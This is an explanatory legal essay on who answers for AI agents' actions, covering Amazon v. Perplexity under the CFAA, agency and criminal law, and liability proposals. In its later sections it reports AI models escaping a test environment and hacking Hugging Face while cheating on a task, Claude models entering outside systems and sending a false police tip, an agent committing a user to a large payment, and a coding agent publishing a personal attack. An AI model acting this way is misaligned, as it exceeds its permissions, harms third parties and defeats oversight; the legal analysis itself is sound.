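An AI agent may turn the user's instruction into searches and further instructions that the user never sees. In the example of the 400 reports, the protected text also comes from the subscription site, so the Munich court's reasoning about memorised training data would not apply directly. A court would have to consider who selected the reports and who fetched them.

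## Who visits the website when an agent browses for a user?

In the United States, the owner of a site that bans agents may invoke the CFAA, the anti-hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how that law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

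### How Comet reaches Amazon

Comet, which Perplexity released in 2025, is a browser that runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to find a kettle there. The browser requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot, and sometimes relevant browsing history, to Perplexity's servers and follows the instructions they return, such as clicking a link. The browser then requests the next page from Amazon.

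Judge Milan Smith (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, described Amazon's servers as receiving requests only from the customer's computer. But Perplexity's Assistant can't carry out the customer's task without Perplexity's servers, which tell it how to navigate the site.

### Amazon's refusals and the March injunction

Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to enter Amazon's store. Amazon repeated this after the Assistant started shopping there.

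Amazon had trouble enforcing its refusal because of the user-agent string, a short piece of text that browsers use to identify themselves to websites. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would have shown when a customer had switched on an AI agent and so let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant at first. The companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

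Amazon had more than one reason to want to block the Assistant. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy accepts that websites have real interests in preventing fraud, protecting accounts and knowing when software is using their sites. He also points out that Amazon earns money from advertising and product placement, which have little effect on an agent with precise instructions about what to buy.

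Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the case was close but granted an injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity, through its Comet browser, had accessed customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon easily showed the $5,000 loss the CFAA requires, because its staff had spent many hours developing tools to detect and block Comet.

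Besides banning Perplexity's agents, the order barred the company from creating or using Amazon accounts for them and required it to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)). The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal, so it never took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

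McCarthy called the order a "shockingly poor effort" to deal with the technology. Chesney had not discussed whether an agent is more like a browser or a human assistant who borrows the customer's password, or whether carrying out a customer's task differs from harvesting data.

### What the two companies argued

Perplexity compared the Assistant with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at the checkout without Apple visiting Amazon. Perplexity argued that "access" means gaining entry to a computer system, as the Supreme Court had said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and that no Perplexity computer had entered Amazon's. The pages went to the customer's computer first, and Perplexity received only screenshots. Perplexity added that software has no intention of its own, so any intention to enter was the customer's.

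Amazon replied that Safari, unlike the Assistant, does not decide how to move around an online shop. Perplexity had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Amazon argued that the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed it.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested a third analogy, in which the customer gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He said much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of Perplexity's comparison with ordinary browsers. On 4 August, however, they ruled in Perplexity's favour.

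### Why the Ninth Circuit chose the user

Smith began with the word "whoever", which refers to a person, and in law a person includes a company. The Assistant is neither a human nor a company, so Smith reasoned that it is a tool, "however advanced", and cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.

This did not decide the case, because Perplexity is a company and "whoever" covers companies. A person can also break into a computer with software that works by itself. Ballard Spahr (2026) gives the example of *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the CFAA conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The Ninth Circuit therefore had to decide whether Perplexity had used its tool to enter Amazon's computers.

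The court held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers. Following *Van Buren*, Smith took "access" to mean entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder or database. For the technical facts, he relied on a brief supporting Perplexity from the digital rights group EFF, the browser maker Mozilla and others. According to the brief, only the browser communicates with a website's server, and Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's. Smith concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, and that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help.

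Smith's view that the customer is the one who enters the website is supported by a comparison with a friend being guided through a building by telephone. The guide has not entered the building, even if they choose every turn, although they may be liable for helping a trespasser. The Assistant is like the guide, and the customer is like the friend. The comparison is weaker when the customer gives the Assistant one instruction and then does something else while it clicks through a dozen pages. Smith did not explain why the customer is the one entering each of those pages.

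Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law narrowly. Amazon's claim was civil, but the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and its words have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Congress had wanted to stop hacking, and he thought that applying the law to Perplexity would require a novel interpretation far from that purpose.

The California claim failed for the same reason, though this part of the decision is less convincing. California's law covers both accessing a computer and causing someone to access it, and it defines access to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's instructions seem to be at least one cause of the agent's clicks, and two people can cause the same event. Smith accepted that the California definition might be broader, but he did not explain why the user alone had caused the access.

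Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that customers would think less of Amazon as a result. The court doubted that customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame Amazon for its mistakes. Amazon's expert also described security risks, but only one of his examples involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. The court vacated the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney.

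### Does the ruling protect users?

Smith worried about what Amazon's interpretation would mean for ordinary shoppers. If Perplexity committed a crime by entering Amazon's computers, a customer who had asked it to go there might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding and abetting. He thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to access computers illegally. Ballard Spahr notes that the order specifically mentions people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully.

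But the court's interpretation also leaves users with some risk. Amazon's reading implies that the customer might have helped with Perplexity's unlawful access, while the court treats the access as the customer's own, which makes the customer directly responsible if it is unauthorized. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's users. The court did not decide whether their access was authorized.

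Users would have a good defence against a claim of unauthorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police sergeant searched a licence-plate database for money, which his department's policy forbade. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database and the policy only limited his reasons for using it. In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, Wu applies the same reasoning to agents, arguing that a customer with a valid Amazon account may enter the site and that a ban on certain software restricts only how they enter. However, the Supreme Court left open whether restrictions other than a login can make access unauthorized.

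### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

Chesney had relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting their friends to join, and sent the invitations through Facebook. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable under the CFAA because it needed permission from both the users and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

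The resemblance to Comet is obvious. Both companies had their customers' permission, both knew that the website's owner objected, and both carried on.

Smith answered that the judges in *Power Ventures* had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had concentrated on whether the access was authorized. He wrote that the two cases differed "in several respects", but he set out only this one, and he conceded that the earlier opinion implied that Power had accessed Facebook's servers.

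The Power and Perplexity cases appear to differ in where the requests came from. PYMNTS describes how Power got around Facebook's blocks on IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. This suggests that at least some requests came from computers Facebook associated with Power. Blocking Perplexity's addresses would not keep Comet out because, on the facts before the court, Comet's requests come from the customers' own computers.

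The two cases can therefore be reconciled if what matters is which computer contacts the website. But then, if two companies offered the same shopping agent and gave it the same instructions, only the company that ran the browser on its own servers would need Amazon's permission. This would be odd, because Amazon would have the same reasons for wanting to exclude both companies' agents.

McCarthy distinguishes the cases by what the companies did. Power imported Facebook users' information into a competing service and used those users' networks to market itself, whereas a Comet customer is still shopping on Amazon and has delegated some of the work. This explanation has more to do with the purpose of the CFAA, but the Ninth Circuit did not adopt it.

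Perplexity preferred *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 federal district court decision from California. BrandTotal offered a browser add-on that recorded the data Facebook sent to people as they used the site normally. The court held that this did not violate the CFAA because the add-on collected data that had already reached the user and did not itself communicate with Meta's servers.

Amazon objected that the Assistant actively navigates its site, and Smith agreed that it appeared to do more than collect data passively. *BrandTotal* is therefore a good precedent for the screenshots, which Perplexity receives from the customer's computer. It is a weaker precedent for the clicks, because they cause Amazon's servers to send pages that the customer may never have asked for. Neither precedent establishes who requests those pages.

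### Where the agent runs and whose errand it is on

Some lawyers would focus less on who accessed the website than on whether they had the user's authority. Orin Kerr, whose work the Ninth Circuit had quoted in an earlier CFAA case, proposed such a test in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, published in Reason before the ruling. He had once given an assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect his students' assignments. When she logged in to do that, she was acting as his agent, so his authorization covered her. If she had used the password for her own purposes, she would have been in the same position as someone who had stolen it.

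Under Kerr's test, Perplexity could have accessed Amazon's computers without breaking the law if it was acting for the customer. The test is hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*, which allowed the website's owner to overrule the user's permission. Kerr called that decision a complication. He wrote that, together with a later Ninth Circuit case, it suggests the owner's limits matter under the CFAA only if the site requires authentication, such as a password.

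He also questioned whether every login creates the kind of barrier the law protects. Many shops ask for an account mainly to track their customers or offer them discounts. Amazon's accounts hold delivery addresses, payment details and past orders, so parts of them look private, but a court might take a different view of the product pages that anyone can see. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide this.

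Wu, a former attorney at Davis Polk, develops a similar idea for AI companies. He argues that a test based on where the software runs won't last, because agents increasingly run on their providers' computers. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent in 2025, for example, it said the agent worked on "its own virtual computer". Wu proposes that courts presume a company has the user's authorization when its agent carries out the user's task. A website could rebut this presumption by showing that the company had used a particular visit for its own purposes.

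Perplexity would win under Wu's test too, because Chesney had found that the company sent account data to its servers to do what customers asked. Wu does not think the alleged change to the user-agent string would alter the result, since the customers' passwords were still valid and Amazon had blocked only the software they used.

The advantage of this approach is that a company can't change the answer by moving its software from one computer to another. But it would be harder to apply when motives are mixed. An agent might buy the kettle the customer wanted but choose the seller that pays the agent's developer a commission. The website's operator would see a normal purchase and not know what the customer had asked for. Wu replies that website operators can examine the requests that reach their servers and get the rest through evidence disclosed in a lawsuit, but this is expensive for both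 sides.

Goldman connects the ruling to earlier disputes about who acts online. He uses *Cablevision*, in which the customer made the recording, to ask his students who makes the copies when someone browses the web. He also recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster successfully sued a company that supplied automated buying software to ticket brokers. As he understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but RMG passed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning might mean that Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Or a software company may become the actor if it gives enough help. Goldman warns that nobody yet knows how much help is enough, so courts are likely to reach inconsistent results and defendants will face high costs.

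EFF called the Ninth Circuit's ruling correct both legally and technically. McCarthy wrote that the court had replaced a bad precedent with a better one, although he noted that Perplexity might still lose on other grounds. He had reason to welcome the ruling, because the March order would have let a website bring a claim under a hacking law over any logged-in agent it objected to. But the court avoided that result by relying on a feature of Comet that other agents may lack.

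### What the court left open

Smith emphasised that the court was not creating a general set of rules for AI agents. The decision concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to succeed on the evidence so far. They left several matters undecided:

- **Control over the agent.** With different evidence, a court might find that Perplexity controls the Assistant in such a way that the company itself enters Amazon's servers.
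- **Other claims.** The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs.
- **The rest of the CFAA.** The court did not consider whether the access was authorized or which losses count. The need for intent raises a separate difficulty when no person chose the intrusion.
- **Terms of service.** Amazon may still regulate its customers' access by contract.

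Smith did not say what kind of control would be enough. If it is enough that the company's own computers contact the website, a developer that runs the whole agent in its data centre has a much weaker case than Perplexity. The developer does this in versions A and B of the 400 reports example. In version C, the software and the model run on the user's machine, and the developer's case is even stronger than Perplexity's because no instructions come from the developer's servers.

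If making the decisions counts as control, it matters how much the user's instruction leaves to the agent. Amazon raised this point on 18 August in its request for a rehearing before 11 of the court's judges. It argued that a user may say "order paper towels", and Perplexity's system then chooses to enter Amazon's store, presents the customer's stored login details and clicks through the secured pages. "Perplexity made all the decisions and took all the actions," Amazon wrote, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

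This was probably Amazon's best argument. Smith had described a user who directs the Assistant to find something on Amazon.com, and it is natural to say that this user visits Amazon. It is less natural if the user never mentioned Amazon and would have been happy with any shop. Amazon still overstated the point, because the user had asked for the purchase and had let the Assistant use the account.

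Amazon also complained that the judges had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). Appeals courts generally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but decide for themselves what a statute means. Determining who "accessed" a computer requires both a factual finding about how the messages travelled and a legal judgment about whether sending instructions counts as entry.

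The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon, arguing that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

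### Amazon's new complaint and the block on Muse

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that it accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. If Amazon can prove that those servers did contact Amazon's, Perplexity will lose the main factual basis for the August decision. The decision would remain a precedent for agents that work as the court thought Comet did, but it might no longer protect Comet.

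Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal AI agent. It told customers who sent Muse to shop there that access by an unauthorized agent violated its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the service.

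Constantin observes that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law in both disputes. This avoids the difficulty over the word "access", but Amazon's customers are the people who have most clearly agreed to its conditions. To hold an AI company liable, Amazon would have to show that the company was itself bound by the conditions, or use another claim, such as that the company wrongfully induced customers to break them. Amazon could also close the accounts of customers who use agents, but Wu found nothing in the court record suggesting that it had done this to anyone using the Assistant.

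## Who answers for a harmful step that nobody asked for?

An agent can harm a third party while carrying out a lawful task. In the IMDA working group's example, Alice's agent hacked into a cloud provider's servers while signing her up for a class. Perplexity's customers wanted its agent to visit Amazon, but neither Alice nor the company that built her agent wanted the hacking.

The law has detailed rules about who pays when someone does something unlawful while working for someone else. We can start with those rules by supposing that Alice had used a human assistant.

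### If Alice had sent a human assistant

Agency law decides whether the assistant's promises bind Alice and whether she must pay for harm the assistant does.

Whether Alice is bound by a promise the assistant makes for her depends on the assistant's authority. The assistant has **actual authority** to do something if they reasonably believe, from what Alice has said or done, that she wants them to do it. An instruction to book the class therefore covers paying the normal fee. The assistant has **apparent authority** if the other side reasonably believes, from what Alice has said or done, that the assistant may act for her, so the assistant can't create it just by claiming to have it. If Alice has told the gym that the assistant handles all her bookings, she may have to honour a year's membership that she had privately told the assistant not to buy. Alice can also approve an unauthorized deal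 afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping its benefits.

None of this helps the cloud provider, because it made no deal with anyone. It would rely on *respondeat superior*, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An employee can disobey instructions and still act within that scope. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, employees act outside the scope of employment when they pursue an independent course of conduct not meant to serve the employer at all. An assistant who hacks a server to finish Alice's booking is trying to serve Alice, so the provider would have an arguable claim against her.

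Alice would be less likely to be liable if she had hired an independent contractor, such as a booking service that decides how to do the work. Someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs, with exceptions for cases such as careless hiring or especially dangerous work. A worker is an employee rather than a contractor if the employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of the work.

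The human who did the hacking is personally liable, whether as an employee or a contractor. Under respondeat superior, the victim of an employee's hacking can also sue the employer, who usually has more money.

### Why these rules do not apply directly to software

The Restatement requires an agent to be a person. Its 2006 commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even if a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland also looked at English and Australian law and likewise concludes that an AI system is not an agent in the legal sense, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026).

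Respondeat superior makes an employer liable only if the employee has committed a tort, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. Software has no legal duties, so it cannot breach one. A court could pretend that the agent was human and consider whether that human would have committed a tort, but the Institute warns that this may hide important differences between people and AI systems. If the law gave AI agents duties of their own, a breach could make the principal liable without the court having to pretend.

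Courts can often avoid the problem by treating the software as part of the operator's business. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early example. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket date, even after travelling. Another page of the website said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

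Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate. The tribunal awarded the claimant, Moffatt, about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

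*Moffatt* is a limited precedent. No other court has to follow it, and it rests on the airline's own carelessness, so it does not establish that a business is automatically liable for whatever its software does. The case also involved wrong information given to a customer rather than harm to a stranger.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, whom Willison (2026) quotes, would go further and treat an AI agent as the legal agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. They argue that a company would otherwise have a reason to replace its human writers, lawyers or doctors with AI, to avoid paying for their mistakes. This is a strong argument against a business like Air Canada, which chose the software and presented it to the public as its own. It is less helpful in Alice's case, because she sent the agent to book the class but another company may run it and decide what it can do, so both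 could be said to have deployed it.

### When a person directs the crime

Most serious crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind, and these sometimes belong to different people. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes *Saunders and Archer*, an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder. His wife was an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out a crime for another person without knowing it. The law treats the person behind an innocent agent as the one who committed the crime, not as a helper.

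The rule concerns human agents, but the same reasoning applies to software. In version A of the 400 reports example, the user orders the agent to bypass the site's ban. If doing so were a crime, the user would be the obvious defendant, and the court would not have to decide whether the agent had a mind.

It also works if an outsider hijacks Alice's agent and makes it steal data, because the outsider wanted the theft and used the agent to commit it. But the victim may never find the outsider, and McCullagh argues that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable for a hijacked system only if their own conduct, such as poor security, contributed to the risk.

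An agent may also commit a worse crime than the one the user ordered. Krook suggests that the user is liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possibility. This relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 decision that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence that someone intended to assist or encourage the further crime. An English user who orders a small fraud and merely realises that the agent might commit a large one is therefore less exposed to liability than Krook suggests.

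### When nobody intended it

The user's aim may instead be lawful. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through freelance websites to register the company and hold meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the hired workers may have seen only their own harmless-looking tasks. All of these people could be innocent agents, but no guilty person is directing them.

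Prosecuting a company does not solve the problem, because a company's guilty mind normally has to come from a human. As Tech Policy Press' *Make AI companies criminally liable for preventable harm* explains, American law attributes to a corporation what its employees do within the scope of their employment and for its benefit. English law is narrower and requires that a senior manager was acting within their authority. An AI agent does not fit either rule, because it is neither an employee nor a manager.

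Krook thinks an Australian doctrine called systems intentionality might help. Under it, a court infers a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A company that released agents with hardly any testing might count as reckless even if no single employee was. He accepts that applying the doctrine to crimes by AI agents would require changes to the law.

### The intrusions of 2026

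These arguments were mostly hypothetical until July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken into another company's systems. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes the incident. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It kept them in a closed test environment with one restricted link to the outside. The models got out on 9 July. Two days later they entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and carried out about 17,000 actions in less than two days.

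Klonick (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models were trying to cheat on a task, not to harm Hugging Face. OpenAI had set the task, chosen the models, reduced the safeguards and arranged the test environment. No customer was involved, and nobody at OpenAI had told the models to enter Hugging Face.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review its own security tests. The company found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected. Again, the task came from a test, not a customer. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* later counted four such cases at Anthropic, and adds that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May.

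Unwanted steps can include false reports as well as intrusions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), in July one of the company's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

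The tip shows that the gap extends beyond hacking. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to report an incident to the police knowing that it did not happen. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it, nobody there knew that it was false.

### Why lawyers doubt that the CFAA applies

The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would make them read like a criminal's confession. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes him and explains why a prosecution would still be difficult. Under the CFAA, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized, but no human at OpenAI or Anthropic had directed or suggested the intrusions.

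Ohm's comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the missing element, because a human employee can form the necessary intent. The comparison fits Anthropic's cases less well than OpenAI's. If Anthropic had told a human tester that there was no internet connection, the tester might honestly have believed that the target was part of the exercise, and so might have lacked that intent too.

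Several former Justice Department lawyers are doubtful. Leonard Bailey, who led a cybersecurity unit there, told Johnson that he would not look to the CFAA as it stands. In Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Kiran Raj says that even if an agent intends something, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that, unlike earlier AI hacking, the Hugging Face case involved neither a malicious human nor step-by-step human direction.

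Cohen and her colleagues argue the opposite. One part of the CFAA applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might meet this standard if it deliberately turned off a highly capable model's safeguards, gave it a hacking task and left it some connection to the outside. They cite *United States v. Morris*, the case of the self-replicating program, and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021). In *Bowen*, a court allowed a claim that Porsche had intentionally accessed a car's system by sending a remote software update, even though Porsche had not meant to cause the resulting damage.

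The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* argues that even the provisions aimed at carelessness require intentional access, and that only the damage can be reckless. This seems the better reading, and the cases support it. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. Both were surprised by the damage, whereas OpenAI says it was surprised by the access itself.

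A company's legal position may get worse with each incident. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know its product was capable of it. Earlier incidents would help prove that a company knew of a general danger, but not that it knew about a particular intrusion. The law professor Ryan Calo thinks a prosecutor would have to show that the company was substantially certain a crime would occur and went ahead anyway, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). A handful of incidents would not meet that standard, because they don't make another one nearly certain.

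British law has a similar gap, because the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorized.

Prosecutors also seem reluctant to bring such a case. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. But another former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, told Tucker that the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that it might want to make an example of one. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion.

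### Possibly no one is liable

A civil claim needs less proof than a prosecution, but the victim still has to find someone who did something wrong. In a passage that eNCA quotes, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, writes that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for the employee's wrongful conduct. He says the law treats an AI agent's intrusion very differently, "at least for now".

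When a human employee causes harm, the company pays even if it hired and supervised that person carefully. If an AI agent causes the same harm, the victim must usually prove that the company itself was careless or supplied a defective product. If neither is true, possibly no one is liable. Hugging Face's loss and OpenAI's benefit from the work would be the same whether an employee or an AI agent did it.

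Weil would close this gap with strict liability. He has argued that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI like keeping wild animals, so that the developer would pay for harm without proof of negligence. Others prefer to keep a negligence test, partly because some accidents may be impossible to foresee. The gap is not unique to AI, since the law often leaves a loss with the victim if nobody could reasonably have prevented it. But AI agents may make such losses more common, and the companies that profit from the agents are usually better able to insure against them than a stranger who is harmed.

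The word "rogue" also does not rule out human fault. Klonick thinks self-serving hype about the Hugging Face intrusion is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. People at OpenAI decided to reduce the safeguards and allow an outside link. Those decisions may not amount to hacking, but a court in a civil case can examine whether they were reasonable. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not take legal action for now.

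### Does it matter how much the user controlled?

*Acting with AI*, a June 2026 paper by Yiheng Yao of Stanford University, tries to fill the gap in civil law by comparing each use of AI with a familiar human relationship. The comparison depends on who planned the harmful step:

| Relationship between user and AI | Closest human or legal comparison | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The user controls every step | An ordinary tool | The maker, if the tool was defective or lacked proper warnings |
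| The user sets the aim and the agent chooses the means | An independent contractor | Usually the developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
| The AI gives advice and a person carries it out | A professional relying on a consultant | The person who failed to check, the supplier that hid the uncertainty, or both |
| The agent replaces the user's aim with another | An employee on a "frolic", who has abandoned the job for purposes of their own | The developer, and not the user |

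A court would look at the agent's log, a time-stamped record of instructions, messages and actions, to choose between these categories. Yao proposes four questions. Did a human set an overall aim? Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that aim to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions? Did the agent do something high-risk, such as making an irreversible or legally important commitment, without asking for confirmation? An unauthorized step that is connected to the user's aim belongs in the second row of the table, and a step with no connection belongs in the fourth. High risk does not change the category, but the agent should have asked first.

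The main example is a case the New York Times reported in March 2026. While Sebastian Heyneman was asleep, his agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship at Davos. He said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Yao puts the sponsorship in the second row because it was a means of getting Heyneman into Davos. Heyneman had chosen the aim but not the contacts, the negotiating position or the price. A general request for meetings should not authorize a five-figure payment, so Yao would look first at whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or having to ask for approval. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

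A single incident can span more than one category. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had allowed it to find bugs, submit code and write a blog, but reportedly had not reviewed the post. Yao places the original delegation in the second category and the attack closer to the fourth. The operator's share of the blame depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

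The Hugging Face intrusion would probably fall in the second row too. OpenAI did not want it, but the models were pursuing the task they had been given. The category makes little difference to OpenAI, which was both the developer and the user. It would matter much more to Alice, whose agent also hacked a server as a means to a lawful end, because Yao's approach would usually protect her and direct the claim at the developer or deployer.

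The approach usefully examines the particular step that caused the harm, and it gives companies a reason to make an agent request approval before it spends a large sum or publishes an accusation. But while the contractor comparison might explain why Alice does not pay, it doesn't explain why the developer should. When a human contractor commits a wrong, the person who hired them usually escapes liability because the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent cannot be sued. Yao also compares the developer to a company that gave a contractor dangerous tools without proper limits, but that is an argument that the developer was careless or the product defective.

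The comparison may not protect Alice, because the usual test considers the right to control the work as well as the control someone actually uses. A user who could have limited the agent's permissions, watched its progress or stopped it looks somewhat like an employer who chose not to supervise. Reducing users' liability when their instructions are vague would also encourage them to say as little as possible. Yao's rule about blanket authority partly addresses this objection, since a user who knowingly removes the limits may share the fault.

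The Davos case shows another weakness. Whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship money depends mainly on contract law, not on how much control he had over the agent's methods. The organisers could argue that by letting the agent send messages in his name, he led them to believe it could make a deal. Whether that belief was reasonable for such a large sum would depend on what they knew and on any earlier dealings. If Heyneman had to pay, he might try to recover the money from the developer.

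Yao's approach also depends on logs that the likely defendant controls. OpenAI failed to preserve about 10% of the logs of its agents' activity in the Hugging Face case, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Yao suggests that courts could treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, or require the company that kept the logs to prove its case. Either rule would deter companies from losing records, but it would not show what the agent did where the logs are missing.

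By the paper's own account, nobody has yet tested its categories against court decisions, and users may get used to approval requests and click through them. The log would then show consent to a step that the user had never really considered.

### Is the user like the keeper of a dangerous animal?

In an April 2026 paper, Krook suggests a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which an animal's keeper can be liable for harm it does even if the keeper was not careless. The user would be the agent's keeper. A user who knew the agent was dangerous, perhaps because it lacked safeguards or had behaved criminally before, would be liable for harm it did after escaping control.

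Comparing an agent to an escaped animal is attractive because nobody has to find a guilty mind. Like an agent, the animal acts by itself but cannot be sued. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, made a similar comparison when he told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for not locking the cage. Nelson's example involves carelessness, but under the Animals Act a tiger's keeper can be liable without having been careless.

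Krook recognises that his proposed rule, which was supposed to avoid the question of foreseeability, can still raise it. If misbehaviour is rare and random, an agent may do something dangerous for the first time, and its user will have had no reason to expect it.

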